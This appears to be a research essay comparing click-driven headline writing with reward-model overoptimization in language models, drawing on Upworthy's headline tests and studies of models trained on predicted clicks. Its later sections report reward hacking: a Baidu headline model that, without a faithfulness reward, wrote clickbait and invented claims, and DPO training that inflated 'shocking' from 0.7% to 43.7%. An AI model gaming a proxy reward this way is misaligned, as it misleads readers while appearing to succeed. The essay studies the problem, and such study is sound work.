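The measured share of clickbait headlines depends heavily on the detector and the sample. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (Rony, Hassan and Yousuf, 2017) applied a different program to 1.67 million Facebook posts from 2014 to 2016 and classed 34% of mainstream outlets' headlines as clickbait. The figure was 24% for print outlets, 22% for news broadcasters and 62% for lifestyle and entertainment channels such as HGTV, so a figure for "the media" can be high or low depending on which outlets are included.

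A year without change doesn't contradict the longer trend. At a quarter of a word per year, headlines in Princeton's sample would barely have lengthened, and a yes-or-no classifier could easily miss such a small change. The scores in *Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023* (McCutcheon and Brogly, 2024) are harder to reconcile with that trend. A detector scored the same 451 million texts from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.33. It drifted down slightly before the COVID pandemic and up slightly afterwards. Even taken at face value, the largest of the significant daily increases would add only about 0.01 over a year.

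The sample behind the flat scores includes links that aren't headlines, because the software accepted almost any link or heading of three words or more. These would dilute a change in the real headlines. Both the Princeton data and these scores also begin after Facebook had acted against clickbait, so they may not cover the years when headlines changed fastest. Or headlines may have become more conversational in some ways without becoming text that a detector classifies as clickbait. The last explanation would fit both the rising word counts and the flat scores, but nobody has tested it on a single set of headlines.

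### Style and honesty can move separately

Princeton CITP illustrates how much wording matters with two headlines NBC News ran on the same story about Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. One was "Bernanke: More Execs Deserved Jail for Financial Crisis" and the other was "Bernanke Thinks More Execs Should Have Been Investigated". Wanting someone investigated is very different from thinking they deserved jail. Yet the headlines score the same on word count and on whether they contain a verb, a pronoun or a wh-word, since both have eight words and a verb, and neither has a pronoun or a wh-word.

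A headline can also become more like clickbait by some measures while telling readers more. The Max Planck Society gives "Earthquake in Myanmar" as an example of an old-fashioned noun phrase. A full sentence that also gave the death toll would be longer, contain a verb and probably count as more negative, which would bring it closer to clickbait on those three measures.

In the larger Facebook dataset, Rony and colleagues classed 29% of headlines from conspiracy sites as clickbait, compared with 34% for mainstream outlets. If clickbait style were a good guide to dishonesty, one would expect the conspiracy sites to have the higher share. Nickl and colleagues raise a related worry about programs that look for misinformation by its style. Long, negative headlines full of pronouns may once have been a warning sign, but they are less useful now that reputable outlets write them too.

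To find out whether headlines have become more misleading, researchers would have to compare them with their articles. Full Fact's *The media must stop using misleading headlines* (2021) does this for individual cases. The British fact-checking charity objected to a Yorkshire Live headline that seemed to mean every business in Kirklees was unhygienic, when the article listed only restaurants with hygiene ratings of zero or one star. But a collection of bad examples can't show a trend. For that, people would have to check a random sample of headlines from each year against the articles, using the same rules throughout.

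Another approach is to test experimentally what readers take away. People have long suspected that sensational news distorts what readers believe. Newstex's *The 130-year-old origins of modern clickbait* mentions an old cartoon in which jingoistic newspapers give Uncle Sam dreams of "Conquest and Carnage". StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a report on an experiment in which a misleading headline on a factual article made it harder for readers to recall details that contradicted the headline. Their conclusions remained sound because they noticed the mismatch and corrected for it. None of the studies of trends measures what readers take away, so they can't show whether readers in 2020 were better or worse informed than readers in 2000.

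In the online discussion of *Bad Problems Don't Stop Being Bad Because Somebody's Wrong About Fault Analysis*, an essay that opens with a complaint about a misleading headline, one participant had the impression that headlines for educated English-speaking readers had become less misleading over the past ten years. The participant gave no data and admitted to being unsure of the facts, but argued that headlines might not keep getting worse because misled readers cancel subscriptions or learn to ignore a source, and embarrassed journalists quit. Another participant replied that publishers need readers, and readers demand exaggeration.

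The optimistic view is compatible with everything that Nickl and colleagues counted. Headlines could have become chattier and more accurate at the same time.

### Where the curve would start

Like the KL divergence, counts of pronouns and noun phrases show how far headlines have moved, not whether they have improved. Suppose the share of noun phrases fell from 50% to 20%, where the second figure is invented. That feature alone would put the divergence of the new headlines from the old ones at no less than

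0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats.

This is a minimum because sorting headlines into two groups hides other differences between them. The result would be the same whether the new headlines told readers more or less. Movement away from the starting point isn't even weak evidence that the gold score has fallen, since light optimization improved the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment.

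Engineers can compare every later version of a policy with a saved copy of the original, but headlines have no such fixed starting point, so researchers have to choose a year and a set of publications. The longest series that Nickl and colleagues analysed begins around 2000 with established news organizations, whose headlines were fairly sober. If it had begun with the supermarket tabloids that Newstex recalls for their UFOs and "bat boys", the same modern headlines might look like an improvement. *Click it or Leave it* (2026) traces the practice of attracting an audience with exaggeration back to Renaissance rhetoric and Shakespeare's plays.

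Newspapers were also adjusting their style to win readers long before they could count clicks. *Variation of sentence length across time and genre* (2025) cites research on English newspapers in which sentences of ten words or fewer rose from 5.7% of the total in 1900 to 16.6% in 1993. The researcher concluded that some papers may have deliberately adapted their editorials to attract a broader audience than their rivals. By 2000, newspapers had already competed for buyers for a century, so a curve of headlines starting that year might begin well after the first gains. Even a clear decline afterwards wouldn't show whether testing by clicks had ever made headlines better.

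## Do readers' clicks reward clickbait?

Some features of clickbait increase clicks, but only slightly, and vagueness increases them only up to a point. The best evidence comes from Upworthy's tests, because each one compared several headlines for the same article. Experiments with other readers give mixed results, and in some of them readers clicked more on clearer writing.

### How Upworthy's tests worked

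The Upworthy Research Archive holds the headline and image tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests ran on Upworthy's own article pages, where one of the suggestions for what to read next was the article under test, shown with a randomly chosen headline and image. According to Matias and colleagues, Upworthy ran only one test at a time across the whole site.

The suggestion sometimes appeared at the bottom of the page, where a visitor might never scroll. The archive includes visitors who didn't scroll that far, so its click-through rates understate how often people clicked after seeing a headline. The comparison between headlines is still fair, because all the headlines in a test appeared in the same position.

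Everyone in the tests was already on Upworthy's site, and many had arrived through links friends had shared. Staff believed the audience changed from day to day. If an article about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans could make up most of the readers in the next test. Staff also tested only the headlines they thought might win, so there was no control group. The archive can therefore show which of Upworthy's headlines its readers preferred, but not how a plain newspaper headline would have done against them.

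Papers that use the archive report different numbers of tests, mainly because its creators released it in parts. Of the 32,487 tests, they made 4,873 available for exploring ideas and reserved 22,743 for researchers whose plans had passed peer review. They set aside the remaining 4,871. Some papers give the total for the first two parts, 27,616. Researchers also drop tests that don't suit their question, such as those in which every headline had a different image.

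Some of the tests were also faulty. Outside researchers Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson pointed out that the headlines in some tests had unequal numbers of showings, which random assignment should rarely produce. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to tests run from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, a period that contains 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. They suspect a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software still picked a headline at random, but the cache probably showed that headline to everybody until the stored copy expired. A difference in clicks could then have come from the time of day or a change in the audience.

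The archive's creators now advise against using these tests to study cause and effect. Matias (2024) reports that the teams that had already published such studies repeated their analyses without these tests, and that none of their findings changed materially.

### Negative words and pronouns

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words in 53,699 Upworthy headlines from 12,448 tests. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 showings.

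Upworthy randomized whole headlines, not single words, so a negative headline may have won for a reason other than its negativity. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%. The other headline, which asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes for them, had a rate of 0.21%. The winner was more negative, but it also gave readers a much better idea of the story. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between two headlines.

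Readers' preference for negative words could encourage editors to exaggerate, but it could also help an accurate headline about something terrible get more clicks than one that withholds the details. It therefore isn't necessarily a preference for clickbait.

Other features associated with more clicks are closer to clickbait style. Gligorić and colleagues compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and found that the winners tended to be longer and were more likely to contain "I" or "my", third-person pronouns such as "she" and "they", and the words "a" or "an". Headlines with "we" or "our" were less likely to win, while "you" made no clear difference.

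Pronouns, negative words and greater length also became more common in news headlines after 2000, but their effects on clicks are small. Based on the fitted coefficients, a headline containing "I" or "my" beats an otherwise similar one without them about 56% of the time. A longer headline wins about 52% of the time. Gligorić and colleagues used all their features together to predict the winner and were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved for pairs with bigger differences in clicks, but it never exceeded 58.3%. Most of what makes one headline beat another must therefore be something these features don't capture, such as which part of the story it mentions.

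### How vague is too vague?

To study vagueness directly, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored headlines by how concrete their words were. They used people's ratings of how far each word refers to something they can perceive. On a scale up to 5, "tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. They gave the names of people, places and organizations a 5. They dropped common words such as "the" but kept words such as "this" and "she", because writers use them to open a curiosity gap. They then averaged the ratings, so a headline with two names and one other word rated 3.92 would score (5 + 3.92 + 5)/3 = 4.64. They excluded about 18% of headlines because their software couldn't rate words such as "Obamacare".

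They then checked the software's scores against ratings by 176 people, who judged 320 headlines from abstract to concrete. The correlation between the scores and the average human ratings was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the software's scores are a reasonable but rough measure of concreteness.

Concreteness is also not quite the same as telling readers what happened. "Two Lesbians Raised A Baby And This Is What They Got" mentions people who are easy to picture but leaves out the outcome. An invented headline such as "Peace Talks Fail" uses abstract words but states the outcome. Vaguer headlines probably withhold more on average, but the concreteness score can't identify which individual headlines are clickbait.

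Aubin Le Quéré and Matias compared headlines only when they had the same article and image. They started with 17,867 tests, about as many as the confirmatory set contains without the suspect ones, and ended up with 8,977 comparisons of 35,910 headlines. Their model lets the effect of concreteness depend on the other headlines in the comparison. A headline's own concreteness adds

(0.168 − 0.058M) × c

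to the log-odds of a click, where M is the average concreteness of the headlines in the comparison and c is how far this one lies above or below that average, in units of two standard deviations. The negative coefficient on M is the main result. When the headlines are vague, M is low, the bracket is positive and the more concrete headline does better. As M rises, this advantage shrinks, and it disappears at M = 0.168/0.058, or about 2.9. Beyond that, the vaguer headline does better.

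For the vaguest comparisons (average score 2.06), the model predicts a higher click-through rate for the more concrete headline, at 0.91% versus 0.86% for the vaguer one. For the most concrete comparisons (average score 4.41), it predicts a higher rate for the vaguer headline, at 1.17% versus 1.06%. The table shows how many comparisons fell into each range.

| Average concreteness | Share of comparisons | Effect of a more concrete headline |
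|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | No clear effect |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks |

Clicks therefore peak at a middling level of vagueness. Upworthy's comparisons had an average concreteness score of 3.08, slightly above the point where making headlines vaguer starts to reduce clicks. Although Upworthy was famous for vague headlines, its readers would often have clicked slightly more on vaguer ones. But at the site's average, vaguer headlines would have gained almost no clicks, and in nearly a tenth of comparisons the headlines were already vaguer than the level that gets the most clicks.

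The exact position of the peak is uncertain. The model's estimate comes from comparing different articles, since Upworthy didn't test any one article at every level of vagueness. Stories with many names may also differ in other ways from stories about ideas. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias warn that Upworthy's visitors may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines. Clicks from a newspaper's readers might peak at a more concrete level.

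This peak resembles the overoptimization curves for language models, but here the proxy, clicks, falls once headlines become too vague, so an editor who cares only about clicks has a reason to stop making them vaguer. Readers might still be better off with more concrete headlines than the ones that get the most clicks, but the archive can't be used to test this because it has no data on what happens after a click.

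### Experiments with other readers

Before the Upworthy study, researchers disagreed about whether curiosity headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results from earlier experiments that compared them with headlines summarizing the article. Curiosity headlines did worse in three, better in two and about the same in four. The results would vary like this if the effect depends on how vague the headlines are to begin with. The experiments also used different measures, from real clicks to ratings of how much people wanted to read an article, which could explain some of the disagreement.

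In the first of two experiments in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021), 149 people each saw eight headlines and could press "read more" for any that interested them. Seven of the headlines each had a different feature of clickbait, such as a question, a list or a word like "this", and the eighth had none. The plain headlines got the most clicks, with 84, compared with 77 for lists and 55 for headlines with words such as "should" or "must". People also said that the plain headlines made them more curious than most of the others did. But the headlines were about different stories, so the plain ones may have got more clicks because their stories were more interesting.

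The second experiment removed this problem by using eight headlines for one story about Iran's nuclear programme. The researchers gave each of 249 people one headline and found no significant difference in clicks. But with about 31 people per headline, they could have detected only fairly large differences. They would almost certainly have missed effects as small as Upworthy's, which can be detected only over millions of showings.

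The plain headline in that experiment, "Secret Deal Allows Iran to Expand Nuke Program", is dramatic and also gives the main point. A version such as "What you did not Know About Iran's Secret Deal to Build Nukes" adds a feature of clickbait but little extra reason to be curious. This fits The Laboratorium's distinction between getting readers interested in a story and hiding its content, since a writer with interesting news may gain nothing by hiding it.

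Molina and colleagues also looked at how 371 published headlines did on social media. Four clickbait detectors classified only 47% of them the same way. In the analyses for three of the detectors, headlines with lists or words like "this" or "why" got more shares, comments and reactions than headlines the detector classed as plain. This appears to contradict the experiments, but these features may be more common in headlines from popular publishers and on popular topics.

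Sharing is a more demanding test than clicking, because people share articles under their own names. Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022), in *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, compared Twitter shares for 19,386 articles from 27 publishers and found that clickbait articles got far fewer shares than others. They argue that this is because some readers see clickbait as an attempt to manipulate them and so trust the publisher less.

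The sharing data don't come from a randomized test, so publishers may have used clickbait for articles that few people would have shared anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this and still found a large effect. Upworthy doesn't fit the finding well, since many of its readers came through shared links. But if the finding is right, an editor who followed shares would make different choices from one who followed clicks.

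### When clicks favour simple writing

Following clicks can also make a headline easier to understand. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed 7,371 headline tests that The Washington Post ran in 2021 and 2022. They scored each headline for simplicity, giving credit for common words, readable sentences, an informal style and fewer characters. Within each test, they compared the simplest headline with the most complex one. The simplest headline's lead in clicks tended to be larger when the difference in simplicity was larger.

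At The Washington Post, the correlation between a headline's simplicity and how far it beat the other headline was tiny, at 0.055, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation. At Upworthy it was 0.022. Shulman and colleagues used 22,664 Upworthy tests, so many that the suspect ones must be among them, but the Washington Post result doesn't depend on those tests. The researchers point out that even a small effect matters to a newspaper with 70 million visitors a month. If simpler wording raised the click-through rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, it would bring more than 200,000 additional readers.

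A follow-up experiment gives some reason to think that these readers benefit. Shulman and colleagues showed 524 people headlines, some of which had a simple and a complex version, with each person seeing one or the other. They later asked whether people recognized phrases from the headlines. People remembered the simple versions better and were more likely to choose them. If a headline is meant to inform people even when they don't click, one that they notice and remember is better by a standard other than clicks.

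A headline in simple words can still mislead people. The simplicity score is also higher for informal writing, which is part of clickbait style, so the same change could count as clearer writing in one study and as a move towards clickbait in another. But this is the closest match in the headline evidence to the early rise of an overoptimization curve.

Journalists may need such tests, because they don't seem to know what readers will click on. Shulman and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional writers, many of them current or former journalists. They showed no preference for the simple headlines. When asked to pick the winner in each of six pairs of Washington Post headlines, they were right about half the time, no better than chance.

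### Habits that clicks don't explain

If professionals can't predict what readers will click on, some headlines they write to attract clicks won't get more clicks. Kuiken, Schuth and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment*, found signs of this at Blendle, a Dutch service that sells individual newspaper articles. Its editors rewrote headlines for a daily newsletter and tracked each one's clicks. Across 1,828 rewritten headlines, the average length rose from 6.1 to 12.4 words, words such as "why" and "this" became more than four times as common, and the number with questions rose from 181 to 248.

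Some of these changes appeared to increase clicks. Headlines with pronouns, negative words or words like "why" got more clicks than other headlines in the newsletter, after adjusting for their position. But headlines of more than 50 characters got no more clicks than shorter ones, and headlines with questions got fewer than those without. The editors had the click data and still used more questions than the newspapers had.

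Kuiken and colleagues' evidence is limited because they compared headlines for different articles, and editors may have used questions for less appealing stories. Few of the rewritten headlines were under 50 characters, so a small benefit from length would be hard to detect. At Upworthy, longer headlines did get slightly more clicks. Blendle's click-through rates rose sharply when its editors first began rewriting headlines, so the rewriting as a whole seems to have worked. The editors probably learned a style that worked on average, even though some of its habits didn't help.

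Through habit and imitation, such small effects on clicks might contribute to a large change in headlines. Suppose half of a site's draft headlines contain "I" or "my", and editors publish the winner of each two-headline test. If a headline with the pronoun beats one without it 56% of the time, the share among published headlines would rise only from 50% to 53%. But if writers then copied the published mix in their next drafts, the share would reach about 77% after ten rounds. The starting share and the perfect copying are invented, but the example shows how a slight preference can make a style much more common when writers learn from the winning headlines.

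Writers also copy other publishers' successful headlines. Matias and colleagues note that many publishers adopted headline styles like those of Upworthy's most widely shared stories. A newspaper that did so was relying on the clicks of Upworthy's readers, not its own. If its headlines were full of names, making them a little vaguer may well have brought more clicks, but it couldn't learn when to stop from copying alone. Upworthy's click-through rates fell over the period of the archive, which Robertson and colleagues take as a sign that its style worked best while it was new. A publisher that copied the style later may have gained less.

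Clicks reward writers for making headlines vaguer, but the reward shrinks as headlines get vaguer, and eventually more vagueness reduces clicks. A long-run change in headline style can't show how strongly clicks influenced writers, because some of the change may come from writers copying one another or acting on mistaken beliefs about readers. Engineers can more easily find what caused a change in a language model during training, because they can repeat the training with a different reward and compare the results.

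## What happens when a language model is trained on predicted clicks?

Training a language model on predicted clicks can increase real clicks, but it can also make the text repetitive, exaggerated or untrue to the article. The method is much the same as RLHF, except that the reward model learns from records of people's clicks instead of comparisons made by paid raters.

Training a language model on predicted clicks can suffer from estimation error, if the reward model mispredicts what people will click on, and from misspecification, if people click on text that serves them badly.

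### How well can a model predict clicks?

In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) asked language models to pick the headline with the highest click-through rate in each of Upworthy's tests. GPT-4 was right at most 40% of the time, even with worked examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had trained on the results of other tests was right 46.9% of the time. They say random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but the numbers of headlines per test that they report imply about 25%.

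No model could get every test right, because the winner depends partly on luck. Upworthy's packages averaged about 54 clicks each, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 7. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, therefore also looked at pairs of headlines whose click-through rates clearly differed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on earlier tests picked the winner in 86.5% of these pairs, but in only 46% of whole tests. Without that training, the same model picked the winner in 53.7% of the pairs, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did so in 72.1%.

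The untrained model also favoured headlines with question marks, although these tended to get fewer clicks. Blendle's editors favoured them too. Training on clicks corrected the model's preference and, in this respect, moved it away from clickbait style. Jung and An suggest that a model like theirs could serve as a reward model for a writer, but they didn't test this.

### Meta's ad writer

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained on predicted clicks to suggest variations on an advertiser's text. Its reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, and the ad with the higher click-through rate counted as the better one. On new pairs, the reward model identified the better ad only about 57% of the time. The researchers then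 used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model against this reward model, with a KL penalty. They also penalized length because the model tended to write too much.

For ten weeks, about half of 34,849 American advertisers had access to AdLlama, and the rest had access to a model trained to imitate a curated set of ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Even so, training with a reward model that was only slightly better than guessing seems to have increased real clicks. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run, so they could have rejected the worst ones.

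The reward kept rising during training, but after a certain number of steps the text got worse, with irrelevant or repetitive passages. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, citing Gao and colleagues. The result resembles the second half of the standard curve, since reward rose while quality fell within a single run. However, Jiang and colleagues describe the decline only in words, judge quality by subjective impression, and don't report whether quality had risen first.

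To avoid the decline, the researchers compared saved versions of the model using a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgements. The second reward model could reveal mistakes peculiar to the first. But it was also trained on clicks, so if misleading ads attracted clicks, both reward models would tend to score them highly, and only the human judges could have marked them down.

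### How Baidu's system works

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results for headlines. Its system, GESE, writes several headlines for each item in a feed run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, and a separate program chooses which one to show each user.

The researchers trained a reward model on 8 million pairs of headlines in which one had a significantly higher click-through rate. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3, to write sets of headlines. Leaving out some rescaling, the reward for a set is

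average of (C + λ₁L + λ₂F + λ₃N) + diversity bonus,

where the average is over the headlines in the set and the λs are weights. C is the predicted appeal to clickers and L depends on length. F is the faithfulness reward, which is 1 if another model judges the headline safe and factually consistent, and a penalty otherwise. N rewards novelty, measured by how many characters one would have to change to turn the editor's headline into the new one, relative to the length of the longer headline. The diversity bonus shrinks when the headlines in a set use the same characters.

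Chen and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed to see what each part contributed. The supervised baseline had no reinforcement learning and only imitated headlines with high click-through rates.

| Version | Predicted-click score | Entailment score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 9.16 | 75.66 | 44.09 |
| Full system | 11.38 | 80.17 | 30.92 |
| No diversity bonus | 11.29 | 79.32 | 31.06 |
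| No faithfulness reward | 12.79 | 47.32 | 11.65 |
| Neither | 12.86 | 44.32 | 10.86 |

The predicted-click score comes from a model, not readers, and the paper gives no units for it. The entailment score is a language model's rating of whether the headline follows from the content, so a low score suggests that the headline contains made-up claims. ROUGE-L measures how much of the editor's wording the new headline keeps in the same order. A lower ROUGE-L isn't necessarily worse, since a good rewrite may share few words with the original.

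### What the faithfulness reward did

Without the faithfulness reward, the predicted-click score rose by 1.41 and the entailment score fell by almost 33 points. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking and describe the results as clickbait or hallucinations (invented content).

The baseline, the full system and the version without the faithfulness reward were trained with different objectives, and none is a later stage of another. Plotted in order of predicted clicks, they would still look like an overoptimization curve, with entailment rising from 75.66 to 80.17 and then falling to 47.32. The rise is explained by the full system's reward for faithfulness, which the baseline didn't have. A real curve would require saving the model without that reward at several stages of training and scoring each version.

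Predicted clicks may not be the only cause of the collapse. When Chen and colleagues removed the faithfulness reward, they kept the novelty reward, so the model still earned reward for departing from the editor's headline but no longer lost any for departing from the facts. They didn't report a version trained on predicted clicks alone.

The results suggest that faithfulness required a fairly small sacrifice in predicted clicks. The full system achieved about 61% of the increase in predicted clicks, from 9.16 to 12.79, with no loss of entailment. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose model without this training, also beat the baseline on both predicted clicks (9.88) and entailment (82.93). *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, a 2025 study, suggests why a second goal can require little sacrifice in engagement. It trained a model to make news more engaging while keeping a preferred editorial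 stance, by changing features of the text that strongly affect polarization but have less effect on engagement.

Entailment is itself a proxy, and it covers only part of what makes a headline clickbait. An exaggerated headline should score badly because the article doesn't support it, but one that withholds the main point can score well because a vague statement is easy to support. For example, "Two Lesbians Raised A Baby And This Is What They Got" contains nothing false. The full system could have become more faithful by this measure while its headlines became less informative.

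### Did readers benefit?

Chen and colleagues tested their system on a feed with about 100 million daily users and compared its headlines with the originals. The supervised baseline alone lowered the click-through rate by 1.5%. When they added a program that tried several candidate headlines and increasingly showed those that got clicks, the rate was 1.37% above the original. Replacing the baseline with the model trained by reinforcement learning raised the gain to 2.28%, and the full system, which also tailored the choice to each user, reached 2.57%. The largest increase came from using real clicks to choose among the candidates, which can correct a reward model's mistakes about clicks.

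Dwell time, the time users spend on content, rose by 0.87% with the full system. Chen and colleagues argue that this confirms "genuine user utility" and shows that the headlines were not merely clickbait. Whether it does depends on what they measured, and the paper doesn't define dwell time. If it means total time, the average time per click must have fallen. Impressions also rose, so clicks rose by at least 2.57%, and

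1.0087 / 1.0257 ≈ 0.983,

which is a drop of about 1.7% per click. That is what one would expect if some of the extra clicks came from people who left quickly. If dwell time means the average per item opened, users stayed slightly longer, which would be better evidence for the claim. In either case, it is another measure of engagement, and people may spend longer on an article because they are looking for something the headline promised.

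Users never saw headlines from the version without the faithfulness reward. Its high predicted-click score might not have brought more real clicks, because its headlines were probably unlike many of those the reward model had learned from. Gao and colleagues found that proxies tend to fail in such cases. The collapse in entailment could therefore come from readers' taste for unfaithful headlines, the reward model's mistakes about that taste, or both. Showing both versions to users would help separate these explanations, but it would mean deliberately publishing headlines that the researchers believed were false.

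### How one word can take over

Marketing researchers found a different problem when they trained models on Upworthy's tests. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, reports that standard DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The model also overused certain words and dropped many rarer ones. The abstract of *From What Works to Why It Works*, which describes the same approach, reports that standard training increased the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%.

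A mild reader preference for "shocking" could be enough to raise its use from 0.7% to 43.7%, which multiplies the odds of using the word by about 110. In theory, if headlines with the word have a reward advantage r, they win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + exp(−r)). Fully optimized DPO then multiplies the odds of using the word by exp(r/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 0.1, an assumed but common setting, the increase requires an advantage of only 0.47, or winning about 62% of comparisons.

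The same formula shows that training can be much faster than imitation among editors. In the earlier example of headlines with "I" or "my", ten rounds of copying the winners raised the share of headlines with these pronouns from 50% to about 77%. With the same chance of winning and β = 0.1, fully optimized DPO would raise it to 92%. Real training may stop short of the optimum, but a small, real preference can still turn into a mannerism even when the reward model captures that preference accurately.

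Sudhir calls the result reward hacking, although a change in vocabulary shows only that the headlines moved towards clickbait style. The researchers' remedy, described in *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025), was to have a language model propose and check hypotheses about why headlines win, then use them to guide the training. According to the abstract, human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines to those from standard training by 38% to 31.5%. Because this compares two trained models, it doesn't show whether standard training made headlines worse than they were before training.

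The guided model also produced less clickbait and hyperbole, though reducing them was not an explicit target. But one hypothesis about why some headlines get more clicks is the curiosity gap. A model guided by that hypothesis could avoid words like "shocking" and still withhold what readers want to know.

### Penalizing clickbait directly

According to the same abstract, the researchers' method improved all of their measures at once, whereas the more obvious remedy of penalizing clickbait directly did not.

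Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, use such a penalty without training on clicks. As a language model writes a headline, one guide model raises the probability of words that suit a chosen technique, such as a curiosity gap, and another lowers the probability of words that make the headline look like clickbait. The strength of each guide can be set separately. The researchers regard clickbait as the excessive use of an otherwise legitimate technique, so strengthening the first guide could in principle improve headlines up to a point and then make them worse. But they show only a few examples at two settings of the penalty, and they report no clicks or ratings from readers.

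The clickbait guide was trained on Reuters headlines and exaggerated versions written by another language model. It separated the two almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but that doesn't mean it can recognize a misleading headline. One Reuters headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the penalty on, the system left out the amount and rewrote the headline as a question about cost: "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?"

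## Is the mechanism the same?

The mechanism is partly the same. Publishing the headline that wins a click test is much like keeping the response that a reward model scores highest. But the two proxies fail for different reasons. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments mispredicted the gold score, while a click count measures clicks accurately but doesn't measure what readers learn. Reward models trained on real people's choices can have both faults.

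### How the parts match

| Language model | Newsroom | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | News story | Exact |
| Keeping the best-scoring of n responses | Publishing the winner of a headline test | Close |
| Proxy score | Click-through rate | Exact in use, different in origin |
| Policy | Writers and editors | Loose |
| Starting policy | Earlier headlines | Loose |
| KL divergence | Change of style | Loose |
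| Gold score | How well headlines inform readers | Missing |

The two cases are most alike in how people use the proxy. They use a number to choose among several headlines for each story, or several responses to each prompt. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, without needing readers. A click-through rate depends on who visited the site that day, so a headline that won one day might have lost on another.

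A newsroom differs from a policy in that engineers can copy a policy, retrain it from the same point and look up the probability it gives to any sentence. Writers can also refuse to write a headline they consider dishonest, and Upworthy's editors could publish something other than the headline that won the test. These choices limit how far clicks can change headlines, much as a KL penalty limits how far a reward model can change a policy. But unlike an editor, who can reject a headline because it is misleading, the penalty applies to every departure from the starting policy, including improvements.

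Change of style is a loose match for KL divergence because it may have nothing to do with clicks. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that some changes to a language model's policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a tiny, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. Likewise, headlines may have grown longer because web pages have more room, while changing one word can turn a mild claim into a serious one without affecting the style.

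The gold score has no counterpart in the data, because no large collection of headline tests records what readers learned.

### How much pressure one test applies

Robertson and colleagues counted an average of 4.31 headlines per Upworthy test, with a median of 4. If four headlines were independent samples and the most appealing one always won, the best-of-n formula would give

log 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64 nats.

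Choosing the best of the 25 drafts that Upworthy asked its writers for would give

log 25 − 24/25 ≈ 2.26 nats.

Both figures are small compared with the roughly 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n. If headline appeal is normally distributed, the best of 4 headlines averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 averages 1.97.

How this affects readers depends on the proxy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress the same point for language models in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. If clicks had a correlation of 0.3 with what readers learn from a headline, the draft with the most clicks out of 4 would be, on average, about 0.3 standard deviations more informative than a random draft. With a correlation of −0.3, it would be less informative by the same amount. Nobody knows which correlation is closer to the truth.

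The pressure from clicks at Upworthy was probably between 0.64 and 2.26 nats. Editors cut the drafts to a handful before any reader saw them. The lower figure counts only the final test, which is right if the editors' choice had nothing to do with clicks. The higher figure assumes they could predict clicks perfectly. The journalists in Shulman and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at picking winners, which suggests the pressure was closer to 0.64.

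Writers may also have produced fewer than 25 drafts. Matias and colleagues found 229,049 packages in Upworthy's system, including many that it never tested. Twenty-five drafts for each of the 32,487 tests would come to more than 800,000, so writers either kept many drafts elsewhere or often stopped before reaching 25.

The calculation is only a guide, partly because the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) disproved the common claim that the formula is exact. The usual derivation ignores that the same response can come up twice. If a writer produced the same headline every time, choosing among 25 copies would change nothing, so the real divergence would be zero.

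Drafts aren't independent samples either. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) quotes a slide deck in which Upworthy told its writers that "#24 will suck. Then #25 will be a gift from the headline gods". The company expected writers to run out of obvious ideas, become desperate and try something unusual. If they did, the last drafts would differ systematically from the first.

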